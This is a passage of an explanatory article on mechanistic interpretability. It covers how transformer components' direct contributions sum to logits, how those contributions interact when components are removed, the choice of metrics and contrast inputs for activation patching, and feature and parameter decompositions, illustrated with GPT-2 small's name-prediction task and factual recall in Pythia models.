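# Explaining the behaviour of large neural networks from the contributions of their parts

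## What it means to explain a network by its parts

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Nobody writes down the rules that produce these scores. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them from the trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

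A neural network has many parts that all affect the same output. Even GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons. Explaining a network's behaviour by its parts means finding out how much each part contributed to a given output, and whether those contributions predict what the whole network does, including after someone alters or removes some of the parts. Much of the subject's difficulty comes from the fact that a good account of the contributions does not guarantee good predictions.

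### The running example: Mary or John

In the unfinished sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), as a test case for GPT-2 small. An opening clause names two people, the main clause repeats one of them as the giver, and the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Every prompt can be solved by listing the names so far, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

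Researchers still use the task because the right answer is a single token and the prompts are easy to vary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence above word for word, and *ObserverBench* (2026) uses a version with Alice and Bob for its tests.

The usual yardstick is the *logit difference*. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the difference between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

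$$\text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}}$$

A positive value means that "Mary" is the more likely name. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56. On a prompt with exactly that value, the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name was the more likely of the two on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to the rest of its vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% when the model is scored on producing the single expected token. GPT-2 small is therefore nearly perfect at choosing between the two names but much less reliable at producing the right one. An explanation of the logit difference covers only the choice between the names. It omits any part that raises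 both logits equally, since the increases cancel out, even if the model would never have produced a name without that part.

The baseline also depends on the prompts. Gong and colleagues start from a baseline logit difference of 2.57 on their prompts, so a loss of half a logit doesn't represent the same share of the behaviour from one paper to another.

### From text to logits

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. Each of the model's 12 layers then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. A layer can erase what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

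A layer contains two kinds of part. *Attention heads*, 12 to a layer in GPT-2 small, move information from one position to another. At each position a head distributes a total weight of one over that position and the earlier ones, and this set of weights is its attention pattern. The head then mixes the vectors at those positions in the proportions the pattern gives. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head at position $i$ places on position $j$, the head adds

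$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed in training. A head that works at the final word "to" and places most of its weight on "Mary" can in this way carry the name to the place where the model needs it.

The second kind of part is the *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron). Each layer has one, and it processes each position separately. The block consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and multiplies its own output vector by the result.

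After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. The product with each token's vector is that token's logit.

### Why the contributions add up

Since every part only ever adds to the stream, the final vector at "to" is a plain sum. Leaving out constant terms, it is

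$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{144} h_k + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m_l$$

with $x_0$ the starting vector, $h_k$ the outputs of the heads and $m_l$ those of the MLP blocks: 157 terms in all. This is exact. Standard presentations of the transformer stack the results of a layer's heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which hides the sum, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting the matrix into one block per head gives the same numbers.

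The sum carries through to the logits. Write $u_M$ and $u_J$ for the unembedding vectors of "Mary" and "John", and $\sigma$ for the factor by which the final normalisation divides. Then

$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_{c} \frac{(u_M - u_J)\cdot c}{\sigma}$$

where $c$ runs over the 157 terms. Teaching material from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes the step as moving the unembedding matrix inside the sum. Each entry is the *direct contribution* of one part, the share of Mary's lead that the part supplies itself. One can print the whole list for any prompt, and it adds up to the model's actual output. Few complicated systems allow anything of the sort, which is why explanation by addition looks so promising here. There is already a small blemish, though. The factor $\sigma$ depends on the entire final vector, so changing one term slightly rescales the shares of all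 the others.

### Why addition can still fail

The larger problem is that the 157 terms are not independent. Every part reads from a stream that earlier parts have already altered, and transforms its input non-linearly. MLP neurons are non-linear by design. Attention heads are non-linear because their attention weights $A_{ij}$ are computed by a softmax over products of the vectors at two positions, so what an earlier head added to the stream can change which positions a later head attends to.

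Elhage and colleagues isolate this effect with a thought experiment about models that have attention heads and no MLP blocks. If such a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the patterns held at their recorded values, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, because all the non-linearity was in the patterns (setting layer normalisation aside). But in IOI, much of the model's behaviour depends on the patterns. The late heads copy "Mary" rather than "John" because earlier heads have added a signal that steers them away from "John", and those earlier heads contribute little to the logits directly.

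*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, argues that adding a vector $v$ to the stream halfway through the network does not, in general, change the final vector by $v$ or by any simple function of $v$, because every later MLP block and attention head receives a different input and returns a different output. The note adds that any layered network can trivially be written as a sum of this sort, by giving the latest layer's output a weight of one and all earlier outputs a weight of zero. We therefore can't predict the effect of an intervention merely from the existence of such a sum.

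That objection is sound when contributions are used to make predictions, but weaker when they are only used to describe a single run. In a transformer the weights in the sum are all one, so an early head does contribute directly to the output, and the list of contributions correctly describes the run it came from. The list doesn't show how those contributions would change in a different run. The note also acknowledges that additive interventions often work rather well in practice, perhaps because this architecture makes additive functions easy to learn. How often they do has to be tested by experiment. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), a calibrated sum of separate effects closely predicted new interventions for refusal responses in Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger language model, and terms for pairs of parts brought no detectable gain. For IOI in GPT-2 small, pair terms did improve the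 predictions.

### Components, interactions and tendencies

Erramilli defines a *component* as any unit that one can intervene on. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons qualify, and so do learned features, which are directions in the model's activity that a separately trained model identifies. The definition is deliberately wide and even includes a connection between two heads, which is not a term in the sum above. A *circuit* is a set of components, and the connections between them, that someone claims is responsible for a particular behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI consists of 26 heads.

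To say whether components combine by addition, one has to remove them, separately and together. Let $E(a)$ be the drop in the logit difference when component $a$ is removed, and $E(a,b)$ the drop when $a$ and $b$ go at once. The two are *additive* if $E(a,b) = E(a) + E(b)$. Otherwise the remainder is their *interaction*:

$$I(a,b) = E(a,b) - E(a) - E(b)$$

Two invented cases show that the interaction can be negative or positive. Let $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, and let removal set them to 0. If the output is $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$, both inputs are necessary. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the interaction is $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$. If the output is $\max(a, b)$, either input is enough. Removing one leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1, so the interaction is $1 - (0 + 0) = +1$. Anyone who tested only single removals in the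 second case would conclude that neither input mattered.

In real networks, removing several parts together can do more damage than the sum of their individual effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did indirect object identification (IOI) well after they removed any single MLP block other than the first, but could not do it at all after they removed every MLP block after the first. This suggests that the blocks interact but doesn't measure the interaction, since eleven small losses might add up to a large one. Gong and colleagues did measure an interaction. They found that removing a group of name-copying heads along with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

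The philosopher John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in the nineteenth century. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, he used "composition of causes" for cases where the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects, as with forces in mechanics. He contrasted these with chemical combination, where water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. He thought the additive rule was general but not universal. Another chapter describes the idea of a *tendency*. For example, a force of one ton cannot lift a three-ton weight, but it still reduces the reading on the scale by one ton.

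A component's tendency, likewise, is what it regularly pushes the output towards across inputs, even if other components outweigh it on a given one. In GPT-2 small, for example, two heads in the last two layers push against the name they attend to, and so against "Mary". Other components outweigh them on nearly every prompt, so "Mary" still gets the higher logit. Wang and colleagues detected the heads' effect by blocking their direct path to the output, which raised the logit difference. It is unclear why training would produce such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

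### Many parts, many inputs

"Aggregate behaviour" can mean the joint result of many parts on one input, such as the 157 terms that make up Mary's lead in a single sentence. It can also mean an average over many inputs, such as the figure of 3.56. Explaining each requires different evidence. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half contributes zero on average, but may still determine the answer on any one prompt.

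An average also depends on the inputs it is taken over. When Wang and colleagues kept the weights the same but added a sentence that repeated the right name, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%.

### The order of work

To explain a network's behaviour by its parts, researchers first choose a number to measure the behaviour and a set of parts fine enough to be informative but few enough to handle. They then read off each part's direct contribution to that number, because this takes little computation and is exact for the run being studied. Finally, they remove and replace parts to account for the influence that passes through later components.

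After measuring the effect of removing each part alone, the investigator can try to predict the effect of removing many together. When the prediction is wrong, the cause is usually backup parts, which matter only once another part has been removed, or other interactions that need to be measured separately. To explain one particular output, it may be worth analysing thousands of learned features instead of whole heads and blocks. Any circuit found this way needs to be tested against the full network. Claims about what a part does in general need evidence from well beyond the prompts that first suggested them. In some cases, the investigator can calculate average behaviour from statistics of the parts, without running the inputs one by one. It is reasonable to ask how much the explanation supports only after this work is done.

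## Stating the behaviour and choosing the parts

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in the running example for several reasons: the text is in English, a person's name fits after "gave a drink to", and John is the one giving the drink. No single experiment separates all of these reasons, so the analyst has to specify the behaviour to explain by fixing a set of prompts, a contrast input and a number to measure. The analyst then has to decide what counts as a part. These choices affect which parts later look important.

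### The contrast input

In activation patching, the analyst copies a part's activity from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that this finds only parts that deal with the difference between the two inputs. For example, a model should complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation finds the parts that track the language. Each comparison misses parts that do the same thing in both runs, even if the model can't answer without them.

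The same holds for the Mary sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda start from a version that names John first ("John and Mary … John"), so that the right answer, Mary, is the second name. They list variations like these:

| Contrast sentence | What changes | What the comparison can find |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer is now John, the first name | Parts that carry the answer's identity or its position |
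| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer is now John, but it is still the second name | Parts that carry the answer's identity, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names are new and none repeats | All the parts that matter for the task |

They recommend small variations for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit. Either way, the result applies only to the prompts in the experiment.

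In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the contrast matters. They patched GPT-2 small's attention heads one at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected only one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every technique detected all three.

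Some researchers add random noise to a word's vector instead of swapping the word. Zhang and Nanda advise against this where a swap is possible, because noise may disrupt the model in ways that no real text would. The name movers placed 58% of their attention on the right name on ordinary prompts, but when noise was added to the repeated name, they placed 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

### What each measure leaves out

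The *logit difference* suits a model whose parts add to a common stream. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, a part that always adds 1 to Mary's logit lead scores 1 regardless of what the other parts do. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

But the logit difference measures only the choice between the two names. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (*Summing Up The Facts*, 2023) separate this choice from the task of working out that the next word should be a name at all. They accept the narrower question as valid, provided that researchers are explicit about what remains unexplained.

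The logit difference can miss a large change in the model's output. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, close to the averages for GPT-2 small, a head that adds 1 to both logits would raise Mary's probability to 71% but leave the logit difference unchanged. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage of the measure, since such a head does not help the model choose between the names. They are right if the behaviour to be explained is preferring "Mary" to "John", but not if it is writing "Mary".

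The logit difference can also produce false positives, because it rises when either the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's logit goes down. If a contrast prompt has made the model confident in the wrong answer, "John", a patch that merely damages the model may lower John's logit and look like a partial repair. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this.

*Probability* includes the model's preference for a name, but it distorts the size of contributions. The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability from 27% to 73% or only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Probability can also miss parts that suppress the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the contrast input had reduced the right name's probability to 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads known to push against the right name scored −0.022, which did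 not reach the threshold of −0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and this measure missed both heads, though the logit difference still detected them.

*Loss*, the usual training measure, is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability. It measures relative changes in probability, so it works better when the probability is small. Once the probability is close to 1, however, further increases in the right token's logit barely change the loss. A lower loss also doesn't show whether a part raised the logit of "Mary" or lowered the logits of competing tokens.

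*Accuracy* records only whether the model ranked the right answer first. When many parts each contribute a little, accuracy may attribute the whole effect to the one part that happens to move the right answer into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it better suited to checking a finished circuit than to finding one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that even then, accuracy alone does not show that a circuit reproduces the full model's output.

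For that purpose researchers often use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities of all tokens. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution and $Q$ the altered model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, which makes it useful when some parts work against the right answer. A circuit that omits half the helpful heads and all the harmful ones might match the full model's logit difference, but any resulting change elsewhere in the output would make the divergence greater than zero. However, the divergence also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied, and it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

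The KL divergence has numerical problems too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, a small language model, because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that rounding errors corrupt scores below about one in a million. These errors can change which weak connections pass a threshold, but they barely affect the ranking of the strongest ones.

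### When averages cancel

Positive and negative values of any signed measure can cancel when averaged over many prompts. For example, suppose a model can answer only with one of the two names, and one of its heads favours whichever name came first. If the right name comes first on half the prompts, the head adds 1 to the right name's lead on those prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, so its average contribution is 0. The other parts always give the right name a lead of 0.5, so the total lead is 1.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half. Without the head, the lead is 0.5 on every prompt.

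| Average over all prompts | With the head | Without the head |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Probability of the right name | 60% | 62% |
| Loss | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.11 |

The head's average contribution to the logit difference is zero, yet it causes every mistake the model makes. Averaging absolute values would reveal the head by giving it a score of 1. But absolute values never cancel, so a head whose contributions are just noise would also get a positive score. It is more informative to average separately over the prompts where the right name comes first and those where it comes second, because this also shows what the head responds to.

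Scores can also cancel within a single prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that a part may have positive scores at some word positions and negative scores at others, leaving a total near zero. In the five models of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this cancellation made the signed totals only 7–13% smaller than the totals of the absolute scores.

The loss can be greater when the parts are finer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a neuron's gross contribution, which ignores signs, by the size of its net contribution. In a small network, splitting each neuron's effect into 16,384 paths instead of 128 connections roughly tripled this ratio. The net contribution stayed the same, but the finer division exposed more opposing effects.

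### Parts the architecture supplies

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the assignment of scores to parts *component attribution*. The number of parts depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which offers the following choices:

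| Kind of part | How the analyst obtains it | Number in this model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | From the architecture | 4 |
| MLP block | From the architecture | 4 |
| Attention head | From the architecture | 24 |
| Neuron | From the architecture | 12,288 |
| Transcoder feature | By training a substitute for the MLP blocks | The analyst chooses; the tests used dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 |
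| Piece of a weight matrix | By training pieces that add up to the weights | 38,912, of which 9,972 do anything |

Layers, blocks, heads and neurons require no extra training, and the analyst can intervene on them without first replacing any of the model with an approximation. Layers and blocks are few enough to test exhaustively, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse parts and moving to finer ones. Studying heads shows how information moves between words, and studying neurons gives a much finer account of what happens inside an MLP block. Tests are needed to establish how consistent and specific the resulting circuits are.

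These divisions may not match the model's mechanisms. A neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, and several heads may carry out one mechanism together. An analyst who treats those heads as separate parts may measure strong interactions between them that would disappear if the heads were counted as one part.

### Features learned from the model's activity

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for parts that don't coincide with neurons. It is a small network that takes a vector $h$ of the model's activity, turns it into a much longer vector $z$, and tries to reconstruct $h$ from it:

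$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that $\hat{h}$ stays close to $h$ while only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. Each entry of $z$ is a *feature*, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in the model's activity. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable kind of input, even where the neurons respond to many.

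A *transcoder* has a similar form but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features can therefore replace the block's computation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's features only describe the activity at one point. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can write to several layers. Researchers can use replacement models built from such features to trace a single output in detail.

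Both methods are approximations, and their errors can be serious. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder with 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4. When the autoencoder's output replaced that layer's activity, GPT-4 performed only as well as it had after about 10% of its training computation.

The number of features also depends on how many the analyst allows. A larger dictionary may split one broad feature into several narrow ones, a problem known as *feature splitting*. In the transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained, the number of active features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, so counting features does not measure how many mechanisms the model has.

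### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. It is based on the idea that a network needs only some of its weights on any one input, so weights that it repeatedly needs together may form one mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which writes the network's entire list of weights as a sum of components and trains them so that only a few are active on each input. But each component is as large as the network, so the method needs a lot of memory.

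*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into simpler pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Piece $c$ computes how far its input points along $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. A separate network learns to predict each piece's *causal importance* $g_c$, a number between 0 and 1, for every token. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises changes in the output. A piece with an importance of 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

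Testing combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose two pieces push the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tested them together could discard both. The stricter test also removes each one alone, which changes the output, so it counts both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues made the test even harder by also searching for the combinations that do the most damage. Their decomposition used an average of 205 pieces at each word position. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure in the table), so the method does not seem to suffer from feature splitting, at least in this model.

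Their pieces can also span several heads. Several heads in the second layer attended mostly to the previous word, and removing the contribution of a single pair of pieces destroyed attention to recent words in all of them. This is good evidence that a single head was the wrong part for explaining the behaviour.

The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. A long enough search also found damaging combinations, with the KL divergence rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that complete robustness would not be desirable. They reported that their method achieved a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders, but this advantage disappeared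 when they trained the methods for the same objectives.

### Groups of units that act together

Contribution decomposition (CODEC) looks for groups of units that affect the output together. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, begin by choosing one output number $y$, usually the highest logit. They then calculate how much each hidden unit $h_j$ contributes to it as the input changes gradually from a baseline to the actual image:

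$$C_j = \int \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,dh_j$$

The integral multiplies each small change in the unit by the output's sensitivity to that unit and adds up the results. Unlike a direct contribution, it includes effects that pass through later layers. If every route from input to output passes through the chosen layer, the contributions sum to the total change in $y$.

ResNet-50, an image classifier, has its units arranged in channels, and the units in a channel respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Melander and colleagues added up the contributions within each channel for each of 50,000 images, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive totals. Each feature of this autoencoder is a *mode*, a weighted group of channels that tend to promote an output together.

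Contributions were sparser than activity, meaning that many active channels had little effect on the answer. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, so a channel's net contribution can hide much of its effect. This correlation weakened in later layers.

The modes also helped to control the classifier. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on other classes. Across all 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions were more reliable for finding the necessary channels than groups based on activity. This supports treating the modes as causal units, though it doesn't show that each one corresponds to a single mechanism.

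In a vision transformer, modes based on contributions again worked better than those based on activity, but removing channels was less effective than in ResNet-50. The residual stream carries information past any single block, so removing a whole MLP or attention layer reduced performance by only about 10%. Attention heads were barely more specialised than random groups of the same units. Melander and colleagues have not yet extracted any modes from language models. They have only measured how long the contributions take to compute, which is about eight seconds for a 128-token input to a model with 5.44 billion weights.

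## Reading each part's direct contribution to the output

*Direct logit attribution* extends the breakdown of Mary's lead to the whole vocabulary. It uses a single run of the model to give each part a score for every possible next token.

### From the final vector to the scores

The calculation starts from the sum of 157 terms that makes up GPT-2 small's final vector. The final normalisation does slightly more than divide this vector by $\sigma$: it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, which is $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain that an analyst can merge all of these steps except the division into the neighbouring matrices. If $\tilde u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$ after this merging,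 and $b_t$ collects the constant terms, then

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot x_{\text{final}}}{\sigma} + b_t$$

Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, the analyst takes the value it had on this run and treats it as a fixed number. The formula then splits into one term for each part $c$:

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_c D_c(t) + b_t, \qquad D_c(t) = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

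$D_c(t)$ is the direct contribution of part $c$ to token $t$. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so computing this for every part and every token gives almost eight million scores at one position in one prompt. Most analysts look at only a few tokens, or at the tokens that each part raises the most.

Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers commonly subtract a part's average score over the whole vocabulary. The remaining scores show which tokens the part makes more or less likely relative to others.

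### Splitting a head by the words it reads

An attention head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to. For a head at the last position $i$, with attention weight $A_{ij}$ on position $j$, that position contributes

$$D_{h,j}(t) = \frac{A_{ij}\; \tilde u_t \cdot W_O W_V x_j}{\sigma}$$

These terms add up to the head's direct contribution. Chughtai and colleagues used them to study factual recall in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one head in layer 22 drew on both the name and the words after it. The words "plays the sport of" contributed 1.082 to "games" and 1.026 to "basketball", so alone they favoured the wrong word. The name added 0.397 to "basketball" and less to "games". In total, the head contributed more to "basketball" (1.427) than to "games" (1.354).

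Attention weights alone would not reveal this, because a head can attend strongly to a word and write nothing relevant to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used the split to find heads that retrieve information from long texts. In their tests, a long text contains one relevant sentence, and the answer depends on that sentence's meaning, so the model can't find it by matching words in the question. They scored each head by its contribution to the right answer from the relevant sentence, minus its contribution from an average stretch of the same length in the rest of the text.

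They then disrupted the highest-scoring heads by replacing the vectors that steer their attention with averages. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the expected ones from 0.401 to zero. Disrupting the 50 heads chosen by the strongest existing method, which relies on attention, reduced it only to 0.292.

When Gema and colleagues disrupted heads that contributed just as strongly from elsewhere in the text, performance hardly changed. This counters the objection that their result is circular because removing heads that raise the right answer's logit is bound to lower it. They also made a fairer comparison with attention by keeping the same scoring procedure but using attention weights in place of contributions. Disrupting the heads chosen by contribution did more damage than disrupting those chosen by attention in three of six models, about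 the same in two, and less in Gemma-3-27B.

### A right answer that no part ranks first

A sum can favour a token that none of its terms favours. Suppose a model has to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" and knows only four tokens. The numbers here are invented:

| Part | Italy | Rome | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads "Colosseum" | 2.0 | **2.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Head that reads "country" | 1.5 | 0 | **2.0** | 1.0 |
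| MLP block | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | **2.0** |
| Sum | **5.0** | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The first head gives its highest score to "Rome", the second to "Spain" and the MLP block to "France". Softmax would give "Italy" a probability of 34%, 29% and 29% if applied to each row separately. It gives "Italy" 74% when applied to the sum, because "Italy" is the only token that all three parts raise.

### Factual recall in Pythia-2.8B

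Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They wrote 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the sport an athlete plays, and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. On the Colosseum prompt, the top three tokens were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country unrelated to the Colosseum, and Rome is closely connected with the Colosseum but isn't a country. A mechanism that retrieved only the requested fact would not have raised the score of either one.

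Chughtai and colleagues sorted the heads by splitting each head's direct contribution to the right answer by source and averaging over all prompts with the same relation. In a *subject head*, the contribution from the subject ("Michael Jordan") is more than ten times the contribution from the relation ("plays the sport of"). In a *relation head*, the ratio is more than ten to one the other way. Heads in between are *mixed heads*. They acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and the mixed group's boundary is fuzzy.

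Subject heads contribute facts about the subject, even ones irrelevant to the question. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of these heads still raise the score of "basketball". One head attends strongly to the names of basketball players whatever the question is.

Relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. Chughtai and colleagues checked this by copying the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete into a prompt about another. On average, the model became no worse at naming the sport, so the heads probably carried little information about the athlete. The same test on countries reduced the logit difference slightly.

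Mixed heads, such as the one in layer 22, have both effects. The MLP blocks at the last position behave more like relation heads, raising the logits of many sports or many countries at once.

All four groups contributed substantially to the right answer's logit. After Chughtai and colleagues set aside several parts that pushed against the answer, subject heads supplied 18% of the logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. The researchers also removed each group's direct path to the output, leaving its influence on later parts intact so that those parts could not compensate (an effect known as self-repair). The balance between the groups depends heavily on the relation. Removing the subject heads' direct path raised the loss by 17% for the sports prompts and 250% for the country prompts, while removing that of the MLP blocks raised it by 483% and 207%.

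Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several parts each make a positive direct contribution to the right answer, independently of one another.
2. The parts differ in kind, meaning that they favour noticeably different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce one another on the right answer, even if some parts would rank another token first.

They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "false" is always 1.5, so "true" scores higher only when the number passes both tests. The circuits work independently, but neither can solve the problem alone.

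These conditions differ from the removal test for additive parts. Two identical heads could pass that test but fail the second condition, and a set of heads could meet all three conditions but still interact when removed.

### Later evidence on factual recall

Later studies support parts of this account. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that blocking the last position's attention to either the subject or the relation in layers 10–20 seriously harms recall, both in English and in other languages. This confirms that both sources matter, but not that their effects are additive. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads, so we should not expect equally clear relation heads for every kind of fact.

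Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) directly tested whether contributions add up, in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The year can influence the answer by two routes. The model can use it while processing the player's name, or the last word can attend to the year directly. In four models with 7–8 billion weights, they blocked all attention to the year, then reopened one route or both. They measured how much each change increased the right answer's lead over an answer from another year.

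In three models, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the joint gain. In the fourth, a DeepSeek model, it was 7% lower. This is better evidence of additivity than a list of direct contributions, because it compares separate interventions with a joint one. However, the two routes together accounted for only 69–90% of the year's full effect, and the test covered only facts that the models already answered correctly.

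The same experiments suggest that subject and relation are less independent than they looked in Pythia-2.8B, where Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which the relation controlled how strongly a head attended to the subject. Niwa and colleagues found that changing the relation shifted attention to the subject from some heads to others in every layer. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation and removed only what those heads took from the subject. This changed the model's top answer on 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for randomly chosen heads with matching contributions. The relation therefore affects how these models read the subject, as well as adding its own list of candidates.

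Chughtai and colleagues had seen a related complication in the larger Pythia-6.9B. One relation head favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation. When they stopped the relation words from attending to the name, the preference disappeared. Information about the athlete had already moved into the relation words, so the split by source attributed it to them. The problem is likely to be worse in long prompts, where information can move to more places.

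### Arithmetic from many simple rules

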